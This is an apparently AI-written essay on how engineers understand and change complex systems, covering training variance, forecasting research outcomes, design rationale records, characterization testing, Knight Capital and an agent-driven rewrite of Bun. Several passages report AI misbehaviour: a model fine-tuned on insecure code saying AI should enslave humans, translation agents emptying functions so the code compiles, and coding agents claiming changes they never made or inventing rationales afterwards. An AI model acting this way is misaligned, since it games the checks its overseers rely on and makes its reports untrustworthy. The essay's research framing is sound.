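After the main training, developers usually *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared fine-tuning recipes as though the same recipe would always give the same score. When the researchers repeated one recipe with new random seeds, the scores varied between runs by about twice the sampling error that people usually report.

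Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and the variation there can be large. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new method raises a score by δ, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

runs of each method. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports a σ of about 5 percentage points, which means 16 runs of each method to detect a gain of 5 points and 99 to detect a gain of 2. Hardly anyone does 99.

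But σ depends heavily on the task and the model. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters learnt to write programs by reinforcement learning, and its scores varied by half a point or less. By the same formula, a developer would then need only one run of each method to detect a gain of 2 points, but would need a few more to discover that σ was so small. Even three runs may be too few to estimate σ. *CRAX* (2026) used 20 seeds on each of eight simulated control tasks. On two of them, the other 17 runs showed that the first three had agreed closely only by chance.

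### Can experts tell which idea will work?

Repeated runs measure how much luck affects a result, but not whether researchers can foresee the effect of a change. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs in their own areas and spent about nine minutes on each.

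The majority of the five experts chose correctly for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The best expert on each topic scored 60.0% overall, but Wen and colleagues picked these people by their scores on the same pairs. The experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

The test had only 45 pairs, which Wen and colleagues describe as a challenging subset. Forecasters who are usually right 60% of the time would get 22 or fewer out of 45 in about 9% of such tests. Chance may also have decided some of the published results. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' forecasts, allowed for chance by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds to estimate how much error even a perfect forecaster would make. The experts also had to compare methods from short descriptions, whereas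 a developer who has worked on one model for months may foresee the effect of a change to it much better.

An AI system did better than the experts. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. The system got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right and 77% of the full set of 1,585, so the descriptions contained clues that the experts had missed. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. Training it on reasoning it had written itself didn't help either, so the system's success doesn't show that it could explain why one method beats another.

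As with language models' scores, broad results are easier to forecast than details. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained on the records of nearly half a million machine-learning programs. General statistics about a task were enough to predict many of the programs' scores. But the record of a similar program seldom showed why a given program had crashed, because changing one line can produce a different error.

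### An unexpected effect of insecure code

A small change in training can unexpectedly alter a model's behaviour in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to 20% of selected questions that had nothing to do with code, whereas the original model never did. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

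Random variation between seeds can't explain this result, since other groups have reproduced the effect with many models and kinds of training data. Betley and colleagues also found that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They suggest that the outcome depends on the intention the answers seem to express, not just on the code.

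Nobody seems to have foreseen that training a language model on a narrow task could make it broadly misaligned. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to the researchers' knowledge, no one had predicted such behaviour. They may have missed a prediction, but *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* provides better evidence by reporting that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

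The team discovered emergent misalignment partly by luck. According to *finding emergent misalignment*, an account by one team member, the experiment was meant to test whether a model knows that it writes insecure code. He happened to ask the model how well it was aligned with human values, and still doesn't know why he did. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been very weak, and the team could easily have missed it.

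Researchers have since learnt more about what the effect depends on, but they are still finding new factors. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in larger models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data and found no clear link with size, though it used only one seed for each combination. The training data does not have to be malicious either. In *Position* (2026), between 4% and 6% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic or scatological preferences.

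Even the length of the answers can matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct the misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the researchers removed that difference, the models could again become misaligned, recover and relapse.

### Forecasting behaviour before training

Developers might be able to forecast such effects without fully understanding them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) proposes a benchmark for predicting broad misalignment from the training data alone. Its results suggest that many failures can be predicted, but not yet reliably enough for developers to choose their training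 data based on the predictions.

The size of an effect can be harder to predict than its direction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a prediction method that takes roughly a tenth to a quarter as long as fine-tuning the model. In one test, it correctly predicted that an unintended behaviour would become more common, while simpler checks of the data detected no risk. But the predicted rate was 23% and the actual rate was 63%, a much larger error than in developers' forecasts of average loss. The warning would still be useful, because a developer could test for the behaviour before releasing the model. But she has to know which behaviour to ask about, and before 2025 hardly anyone would have thought to check whether a model trained on insecure code would write that humans should be enslaved.

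## What does it add to know why this design was chosen over another?

A developer who tries two training recipes keeps one and often discards what she learnt about the other. The next person to change the model may then have to repeat the comparison. Since about 1970, researchers and engineers have tried to prevent this by recording a design's *rationale*, the reasons for choosing it over the alternatives.

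### Why this rather than that?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the meaning of a why-question depends on which alternatives the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam ate it and not somebody else, why he ate an apple and not a pear, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. Philosophers call such questions *contrastive*.

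Peter Lipton argued that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a causal difference between the two cases. One of his examples is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a few of them. A man's syphilis explains why he got paresis when a neighbour who never had syphilis did not, but it doesn't explain why he got it when another man with syphilis did not.

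Similarly, "Why three retries rather than none?" and "Why three rather than ten?" have different answers. Three is better than none because connections fail at random, and without retries users would see eight errors a second. Ten retries would handle random failures at least as well, but three is better in an overload. At 1,100 requests a second, a limit of ten would raise the load to about 5,240 attempts a second, compared with 2,262 for a limit of three. On ordinary days, the extra retries would prevent about one error every 35 hours. An engineer thinking of lowering the limit needs to know about the random failures, and one thinking of raising it needs to know about the overload.

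### The designers' reasons and the system's behaviour

Why the designers set the limit to three is a separate question from why users rarely see errors. The service would behave the same way if somebody had typed the 3 by accident. So on both the interventionist and the mechanistic account, an engineer can understand the service's behaviour without knowing why it was designed that way.

The reasons can still help her change it. If the designers rejected a limit of ten because it overloaded the database in a trial, they have already answered a what-if question that she would otherwise have to answer herself. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) warns that designers who don't know the rationale tend to violate constraints and repeat earlier mistakes.

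The reason for a design choice can also indicate the conditions under which that choice is valid. The Ariane engineers left some variables unprotected because they thought those values could not grow too large. Anyone who knew this reason could have asked whether it still held on Ariane 5's trajectory.

You can't always learn how an alternative would behave from the reason it wasn't chosen. If a team picked a database because it was cheap or because a colleague knew it well, a later engineer can still learn from this that she may be free to switch. Reasons for rejecting an option can also go out of date, since a limit that overloaded the old database might suit a faster one.

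### Three ways to record a choice

Kunz and Rittel described the *issue-based information system*, or IBIS, in 1970. Despite its name, it is a method and not a computer program. As Fischer and colleagues explain it, the designers:

1. state a question, called an issue, such as "How many times should the service resend a failed request?";
2. list possible answers, called positions, such as none, three and ten;
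3. write down the arguments for and against each position;
4. decide which positions to accept, which resolves the issue;
5. link the issue to others on a map, with labels such as "more general than" or "replaces".

Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, found two gaps in the method. IBIS had no way to show that the answer to one question depends on the answer to another, and it left out questions that nobody had debated. Both gaps would matter for the retry service. The best retry limit depends on how long the timer waits, and if everyone had accepted the timer's usual setting without discussion, the question of how long to wait wouldn't be on the map. McCall's own version includes every design question and links two questions whenever the answer to one influences the other.

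*Questions, Options and Criteria*, or QOC, came from MacLean and colleagues around 1990. Designers write a question, list the options, and list the criteria for a good answer. They then draw a solid line from an option to each criterion it satisfies and a dotted line to each one it counts against. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, taught it with the example of house shelves, which can be open or have glass fronts, and should be easy to reach but safe from climbing children. For the retry limit, the links would be:

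| Option | Users rarely see errors | Little extra load when the database is slow |
|---|---|---|
| None | Against | For |
| Three | For | Against |
| Ten | For | Against |

The table shows why somebody might choose three rather than none, but its entries for three and ten are identical. To explain the choice between three and ten, the designers would have to add how much load each option causes.

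Michael Nygard proposed the *architecture decision record* in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). It is a text file of one or two pages about a single important decision, which the team keeps with the code. If the team later reverses the decision, it marks the record as superseded but does not delete it. Nygard was thinking of a newcomer who finds a puzzling decision and doesn't know the reasons for it. She can only accept it blindly or change it blindly, and a team that accepts too many decisions blindly becomes afraid to change anything. A record for the retry service might read:

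| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | ADR 7: Limit on retries |
| Context | About 1 attempt in 100 fails at random. Demand is normally 800 requests a second, and the server can handle 1,000 attempts. We considered no retries (a visible error every eighth of a second) and ten (about 5,240 attempts a second if demand reaches 1,100). |
| Decision | We will resend a failed request up to three times. |
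| Status | Accepted |
| Consequences | Users will see an error about every 35 hours. Retries will add load when the database is slow. We should review the limit if failures start to come in bursts or demand approaches 1,000. |

Nygard's format has no section for rejected alternatives among its five parts, so the alternatives appear here under "Context". *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that none of the three formats has a place to record the authority or rule that settled the decision. An engineer who wanted to raise the limit might therefore know why it was set but not whose permission she needs to change it.

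### Writing up a tidier process

Few designs come about as neatly as these records suggest. In *A Rational Design Process*, Parnas and Clements argue that nobody will ever design software by deriving each step from a statement of requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers discover important facts halfway through, and companies reuse old code to save money. Parnas and Clements still recommend that designers "fake it" by writing the documents they would have written if the process had been rational. Whoever later changes the program should revise the documents as if the change had been part of the original design.

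Parnas and Clements argue mainly that readers want to understand the program, not relive its discovery. Mathematicians likewise publish a short proof instead of the convoluted one they found first. But Parnas and Clements make an important exception for design alternatives, recording every one they considered and explaining why they considered it and why they rejected it. Their evidence that the method works is a requirements document for the software of a military aircraft. Years after the software went into service, testers were still using the document to choose their tests, and programmers were using it to decide what a change could affect.

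A tidied record can be accurate about the design even if it is wrong about its history. Suppose a programmer first set the retry limit to three by habit and did the calculations a month later. The record above would omit this, but its claims about load and errors would still be true, and an engineer could rely on them.

### Do the records help?

In a 1996 study by Karsenty, which Sutcliffe and Ryan summarise, designers reused an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem, working from documents that described the solution and the reasons for it. They found answers in the documents to 41% of their questions, such as why the original team had made a decision and what the other options were. The unanswered 59% included questions about the properties of the interfaces and how the device carried out its functions. So designers who had the reasons for the design still wanted to know how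 it worked. The percentages don't measure whether the documents led to better designs.

A controlled experiment published in 2000 tested this more directly. Seventeen people from industry and universities worked on realistic changes to two complex embedded systems, meaning computers built into other equipment. On one system, they worked out the effects of a change significantly faster and more correctly when they had a document explaining the rationale for the software's structure. The results for the other system were inconclusive. The researchers wrote the rationale after the software was designed, so a record does not have to date from the original design to be useful. But the sample was small, and another experiment attributed differences in maintenance time to the programmers' ability, not to the rationale.

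Nygard's evidence is weaker. Six to ten developers joined projects with decision records over about three months, and all said they appreciated the context the records gave them. More than thirty years after research on the subject began, *Design rationale* (2008) concluded that it was still unclear whether the benefits of recording rationale justified the cost, and that many if not most of the proposed systems had received little or no empirical evaluation.

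Some designers do want to know why decisions were made. Stefik, a researcher at Xerox, reports on interviews and observations of people who design heating and ventilation systems. They often searched documents for the reasons, which were often missing.

### Why people stop writing them

During the 1970s, organisations including the United Nations and the West German parliament tried IBIS, but no project got past the pilot stage. Fischer and colleagues report that McCall asked two classes of about 20 design students to record their reasons while planning a shopping centre. This worked well until the students began to draw the buildings, when it became practically impossible to get them to keep recording. In another class, two students recorded the reasoning of a group of five. They filled 175 pages, but the record stopped soon after drawing began because the group became unable or unwilling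 to talk to them.

McCall then filmed students thinking aloud as they designed. One claimed that he couldn't think in terms of issues and arguments while designing, and was surprised when the recording showed him doing so. Fischer and colleagues suggest that designers can't watch their own reasoning while absorbed in the work, just as pianists can't watch their fingers while they play. If so, the record of their reasoning tends to stop when they start making the detailed choices that a later engineer may have to change. Recording designers as they think aloud may avoid this problem. In a recent study of ten people using computer-aided design software, such recordings contained reasons and plans missing from the software's own data.

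Cost is another obstacle. In *The value of design rationale information*, Falessi, Briand and colleagues consider a complete rationale too expensive for companies to routinely write, maintain or even read. The person who does this work is often not the one who benefits. Sutcliffe and Ryan asked about a dozen software designers to use the QOC notation for 15 minutes on a safety device for a gas jet, and about 30% of their discussion was about the notation itself. Eight months later, none of the seven who replied to a follow-up had used QOC again. Most said they had had no opportunity, and their managers had not encouraged it.

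### Reasons written by AI

AI makes decision records easier to write. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), software architects reported using AI to draft them, though they insisted that people should judge the reasons. *GADR* (2026) describes an agent that writes records from meeting transcripts. Senior developers found 23 decisions in five transcripts, and the agent's 17 records covered about 18 of them. But the agent sometimes recorded a tentative suggestion as an accepted decision, a mistake that a reader can catch by checking the transcript.

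When there is no transcript, a model has to infer the reasons for a design decision. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons that five models and human experts gave for decisions on 100 design problems from online forums. The models produced between 63% and 72% of the experts' reasons, but only about 27% of the models' reasons matched the experts'. Zhou and colleagues judged about two thirds of the other reasons helpful and at most 3.2% potentially misleading. The models are old, and newer ones might do better, but the result shows that a model can produce sensible reasons for a decision that are not the ones people gave.

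Coding agents explain their own decisions, but Stetsenko (2026) argues in *Lore* that the notes they attach to their changes usually just summarise the changed code. He proposes adding constraints, rejected alternatives and what the agent did not test, but has not yet tried this on a project. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) presents a tool that records a model's assumptions and alternatives as the model generates code, including decisions too small for anyone to document by hand.

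Researchers have mostly checked whether agents describe their code correctly. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 changes proposed by five agents. An automatic score flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as badly inconsistent with the code, but it caught only 55% of such cases in a sample checked by hand. The most common fault was claiming a change the agent had not made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally matched their code, on average slightly more closely than people's did. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents describe single edits better than people do but are worse at summarising a whole set of edits.

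An agent can describe its code correctly and still give a false account of why it wrote it that way. Suppose it writes that it limited retries to three to protect the database. It may have chosen three because that number is common in its training data, and made up the reason afterwards. To find out, an experimenter could give the agent the same task many times, and in half of the runs tell it that the database can handle any load. If the agent chooses three equally often in both halves, it probably didn't choose that number to protect the database.

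For many modifications, this doesn't matter. An engineer can calculate or test whether ten retries would overload the database, whoever made the claim and whenever they made it. It matters more when a record describes something that supposedly happened. If an agent writes "we rejected ten retries because they overloaded the database in a trial", but there was no trial, later engineers and agents may rule out ten retries because of evidence that never existed. A link to the trial's log would let them check.

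## Can code that nobody understands be changed safely?

An engineer who takes over a program may find no reliable record of the decisions behind it and nobody who understands the code. She can still run the program and write down what it does, then run it again after making a change to see whether any of that behaviour is different.

Programmers automate this with *tests*, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. Most tests check that code does what somebody wants. For code whose purpose nobody is sure of, the programmer Michael Feathers describes in *Characterization Testing* the *characterization test*, which records what the code does now, right or wrong.

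### Recording what a function does

Feathers's example is a short function that seems to strip formatting tags out of text. Web pages, for instance, put `<em>` before an emphasised word and `</em>` after it. Rewritten in the programming language Python, the function has ten lines:

```
def format_text(text):
    result, n = "", 0
    while n < len(text):
        if text[n] == "<":
            while n < len(text) and text[n] not in "/>":
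                n += 1
            n += 4 if text[n:n+1] == "/" else 1
        result += text[n:n+1]
        n += 1
    return result
```

Even an experienced programmer would need some time to work out what this does with unusual text. The blog post *Quote characterization tests* (alvarogarcia7, 2016) quotes the recipe from Feathers's book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, which doesn't require her to work it out:

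1. Get the code to run by itself inside a test. Feathers calls this the hardest part, because the code may be tangled up with the rest of the program.
2. Write an expected result that is sure to be wrong. He gives the function the words "plain text" and claims that it will return nothing at all.
3. Run the test and read the actual result, "plain text", in the error message.
4. Make that the expected result, so that the test passes. Feathers also changes the test's name from "x" to one that describes what he has learnt.
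5. Repeat with other inputs.

A few repetitions give these results:

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| `plain text` | `plain text` |
| `<>` | nothing |
| `<em>big</em> dog` | `big dog` |
| `<b>big</b> dog` | `bigdog` |
| `5 < 6` | `5` and a space |

With `<b>`, the tag for bold type, the function deletes the space between the words. When it reaches the slash in a closing tag, it jumps ahead four characters, which is right for two-letter tags such as `</em>` but one character too many for `</b>`. In the last row, it treats a less-than sign as the start of a tag and deletes the rest of the text.

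Feathers says that whether the output for `<>` is a bug depends on the context. He would usually leave the test in place until somebody decides that the result is a bug. *Empirical characterization testing* (ploeh blog, 2025) points out that nobody should assume behaviour recorded in this way is correct or desirable.

### What the recorded results leave open

Suppose the engineer decides that the missing space is a mistake and changes the 4 to a 3. She runs the five tests and two fail. The bold text now gives `big dog`, as she wanted, but the emphasised text gives `big> dog`. Without the `<em>` test, she would have seen only one failure, assumed it was the change she intended, and released a function that damages text it used to handle correctly.

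Her tests contain answers to what-if questions about inputs, much like the memorised table of retry limits, but she wants to know how changing the 4 in the code will affect the results. She can find out only by making the change and running the tests, and only for the inputs that somebody thought to record. The tests also don't show which behaviours matter. Both failures look the same on her screen, and she needs to know what the text is for to see that one is welcome and the other isn't.

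An engineer can often wait until after she makes a change to find out what it breaks. If she can try the change on a copy and throw the copy away, she doesn't need to foresee the damage. Waiting isn't good enough if the change reaches users before she runs the tests, or if it affects something that no test checks.

### How many changes would the tests notice?

A test that passes whatever the code does is useless. *Characterising song recommendations* (ploeh blog, 2025) describes a way to guard against this. After writing a characterization test, the programmer breaks the code on purpose, checks that the test fails for the right reason, and undoes the change.

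*Mutation testing* automates this. A tool makes one small change to the program, runs all the tests, undoes the change and tries another. The share of altered programs, or mutants, that make at least one test fail is called the mutation score. Suppose an engineer has only three tests for the tag function, with the inputs `plain text`, `<>` and `<b>bold</b>`. Together they run every line of the code, but they miss two of these five mutants:

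| Change to the function | Do the three tests notice? | And with `<b>big</b> dog` added? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 becomes 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 becomes 5 | No | Yes |
| The 1 after "else" becomes 2 | Yes | Yes |
| `"<"` becomes `">"` | Yes | Yes |
| The last `n += 1` becomes `n += 2` | Yes | Yes |

The three tests score 60%. They miss the first two mutants because `<b>bold</b>` ends with its closing tag, so it makes no difference how far past the end the function jumps. The fourth test raises the score to 100%.

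On a real program a full score is often impossible, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. A full score also doesn't mean that the tests would notice every change, because it measures how well they detect the kinds of small errors the tool introduces. For example, none of the four tests contains a less-than sign in ordinary text, so a programmer could rewrite the function to return `5 < 6` unaltered and all four would still pass.

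### Behaviour that nobody promised

When Feathers was new to programming, he fixed a bug and users complained. They had been relying on the behaviour he removed and thought of it as a feature. He concludes that a system in use becomes, in a way, its own specification.

Programmers call a stronger version of this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once software has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it observably does, whatever its documentation promises. Somebody who uses the tag function may have noticed the missing spaces and written a program that adds them. If the engineer then corrects the function, that person's readers will see two spaces after every bold word. People can also come to rely on the order of a list, the wording of an error message or how long an operation takes.

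An engineer can't find these dependencies by studying her own code, however well she understands it, because they are in other people's programs. She can ask the users, or release the change to a few of them first and wait for complaints.

### Knight Capital

In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a morning when a routine change restarted code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest account is the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

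Knight's order router took each customer's order, called a parent order, and sent one or more smaller child orders to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. If Power Peg had been used after that, it would have kept sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

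In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on its eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work.

When the programme began on 1 August, seven of the eight servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

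While the orders were still going out, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The previous version included Power Peg, and orders carrying the flag were still arriving, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Going back to the previous version is usually a safe response to a bad change, but this one was safe only while no order carried the flag, and nobody had written that down.

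If Knight had written a characterization test in 2003 to check that Power Peg stopped when an order was complete, and had kept running it after it stopped using the code, the test would have failed in 2005. Tests of the new code wouldn't have helped, because the new code worked. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the losses. The SEC also found that Knight had no automatic limit to halt the orders once the firm's exposure grew too large. Such a limit would have contained the damage even if nobody at Knight had remembered what Power Peg was.

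### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main language of the web. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he explains that the old version kept crashing or leaking memory. Zig programmers have to release each piece of memory themselves, exactly once, and it is easy to forget or to do it twice. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler, the program that turns code into a form a computer can run, rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

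Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once and finished the translation in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 based on Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a version of the model that Anthropic had not yet released.

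Sumner kept the new program as close to the old one as possible. The agents first wrote a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust, then translated 1,448 files, then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. At one point, when told to get everything to compile, the agents emptied the functions that wouldn't. Sumner changed the instructions rather than repairing the code himself.

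The main check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run on either version of Bun. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Such tests ordinarily check that code is correct, but in a translation they also serve as characterization tests, because the new program is supposed to do whatever the old one did. When the agents first ran the full suite on Bun's shared test servers, 972 of roughly 4,200 test files failed, and two days later 23 failed. Sumner accepted the new code after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he checked that the tests were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

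One test failed because the Rust version had improved on the old one. The test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the old version ran out of memory for keeping track of the levels. The Rust version needed less memory for this and read the file successfully. As with the tag function, somebody had to decide whether the difference was good or bad.

At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw none of the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice, first by Rust immediately and then by another library that the code had handed it to.

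Bun is not quite a case of code that nobody understands. Sumner read much of the translation alongside the original, and argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust code. But he didn't write the Rust code, and nobody could have read a million new lines closely in 11 days.

### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 *regressions*, meaning things that had worked before the change and no longer did. He had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in the two languages but behaved differently. He describes several:

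- In Zig, an instruction inside an assertion, a check that a program makes on itself, always runs. With the Rust version the agents used, the compiler removes the whole assertion from the copy that users receive. One of these assertions also updated a list of files to reload, so reloading broke in some projects.
- When Bun read certain text files with an odd number of bytes, the old version ignored the last byte and the new one crashed. The team went back to ignoring it.
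- An agent left a temporary value of 64 in the code that stores file names. This reduced the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more.

The third is a range of validity that shrank about thirtyfold while the tests continued to pass. Like the `<>` in Feathers's example, the odd byte is a case that a tester has to think of before she can record it.

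Nineteen regressions is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, which seems low for a change of this size. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixed 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig release. Prisma, a customer that hosts other people's programs, confirmed one such improvement, reporting results from the same script on both versions. Memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds on the old version and kept growing, but never went above roughly 118 megabytes in 4,096 rounds on the new one.

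But the 19 were only the regressions known in July, before the first stable release on 20 August. The notes for the next version, 1.4.1, list 202 fixed issues, and Bun labels at least 15 of the fixes as repairs of regressions in 1.4.0. In that version, requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and an option for deleting folders stopped working, which affected packages that relied on it. The notes don't show how many of the regressions came from the translation. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists many new features and more than 2,900 fixed issues in the same release, so other changes probably caused some of the regressions. Repairs can cause regressions too. *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) announced a release on 5 September that fixed two, at least one of which first appeared in version 1.4.1.

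These figures are weak evidence of how often coding agents break things in general. Few projects have more than a million automatic comparisons, and a translation is unusually easy to check. The new Bun was nearly always supposed to do what the old one did, and developers could run the old one to see what that was. When an agent adds a feature, the program's behaviour is supposed to change, so running the old program can't show whether the new behaviour is right.

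### When the same AI writes the code and the tests

The agents that translated Bun could not build their own misunderstandings into its tests, because the tests already existed. For new code, the same agent often writes both the code and the tests. Suppose the agent building the retry service takes "resend up to three times" to mean three attempts in all instead of four. It writes a loop that makes three attempts and a test that expects three, so the test passes. At 800 requests a second, users see an error about every 21 minutes instead of every 35 hours.

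Mutation testing would not expose the mistake. If the tool changes the loop to two attempts or four, the test fails, so the score is perfect. The score shows that the test detects changes in the number of attempts, not that three is the right number. In effect, the agent has written a characterization test of its own code and presented it as a test of what the company asked for.

An engineer can look for such mistakes by having someone else write tests from the original request, without seeing the code. If the two interpretations differ, a test fails and she learns of a disagreement she needs to resolve. This works less well when copies of the same model write the code and the tests, because both may misread the request in the same way, just as identical software failed in both of Ariane 5's guidance units. Bun's reviewers hadn't seen the first agent's reasoning, but they were the same model,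 so they probably had the same gaps in their knowledge of Zig and Rust. They caught many bugs, but the 19 regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests.

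## How well do people judge their own understanding?

Before an engineer changes a program, she has to decide whether she understands it well enough or should test it further. Often she has only her own sense of understanding to judge by. Psychologists have found that this sense is unreliable, and that many people think they know how an ordinary device works until somebody asks them to explain it.

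### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure, in which participants:

1. learnt to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding;
2. rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener;
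3. wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, showing how each step caused the next;
4. answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism;
5. read an expert's explanation.

Participants re-rated their original understanding after each of the last three steps. Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped sharply each time and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. The illusion is easy to reproduce. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

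Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults are much more accurate about how well they know facts, procedures and stories than about how well they understand how things work. Somebody who claims to know a country's capital, how to bake a cake or the plot of a film is usually about right. Keil therefore argues that the illusion is not just general overconfidence.

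### Drawing a bicycle

A drop in ratings shows that people changed their minds, but not how much they knew. In 2006, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson published a more direct test. She gave people a sketch of a bicycle that lacked the pedals, the chain and part of the frame, and asked them to draw in the missing parts. She then asked them to choose the correct position of each part from four pictures. She counted only errors that would seriously impair how a bicycle works.

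| Group | People | At least one error in the drawing | At least one error in choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling enthusiasts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |

The second group did worse than the first largely because of who was in it, not because of the hint. Almost all the non-experts had learnt to ride a bicycle. Their most common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Others drew a frame that joined the two wheels, which made steering impossible. They could have noticed either mistake by asking what would happen if the rider turned the handlebars.

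Before the test, the first two groups rated their knowledge of how bicycles work at 4.6 and 4.2 out of 7 on average, and the enthusiasts rated theirs at 5.4. Within each group, people with higher ratings tended to make fewer errors, but the ratings accounted for only about 12% to 18% of the variation in errors (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 in size).

### Why people overestimate what they know

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people confuse what they remember about a device with what they could work out by looking at it. Lawson's results fit this, since non-experts did far better with a bicycle in front of them. Similarly, an engineer with the code open can see the retry limit. That is often enough, but she can't see directly from the code how the load will change when the database slows down.

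People may also confuse levels of description. A driver who can say that the brakes stop the car may feel she also understands the brake lines and pads. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it while connecting a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. An operator who knows how to change the retry limit might therefore rate her understanding highly because she has answered an easier question than the one she was asked.

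Two other suggested causes help explain why people judge their knowledge of facts and procedures more accurately than their understanding of devices. Unlike recalling the capital of Peru, explaining how a lock works has no obvious end, so people find it hard to tell in advance whether they could finish. People also rarely explain how devices work, so they seldom find out that they can't.

Nathaniel Rabb, Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman proposed in 2019 that people mistake having access to knowledge for having the knowledge themselves. Someone with a phone or an expert nearby may feel that she knows things she would have to look up or ask about. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will increase as AI makes answers easier to get. Access is sometimes enough for an engineer whose coding agent can explain any line on request, provided that the agent's answers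 are correct and she knows what to ask.

### What does a lower rating measure?

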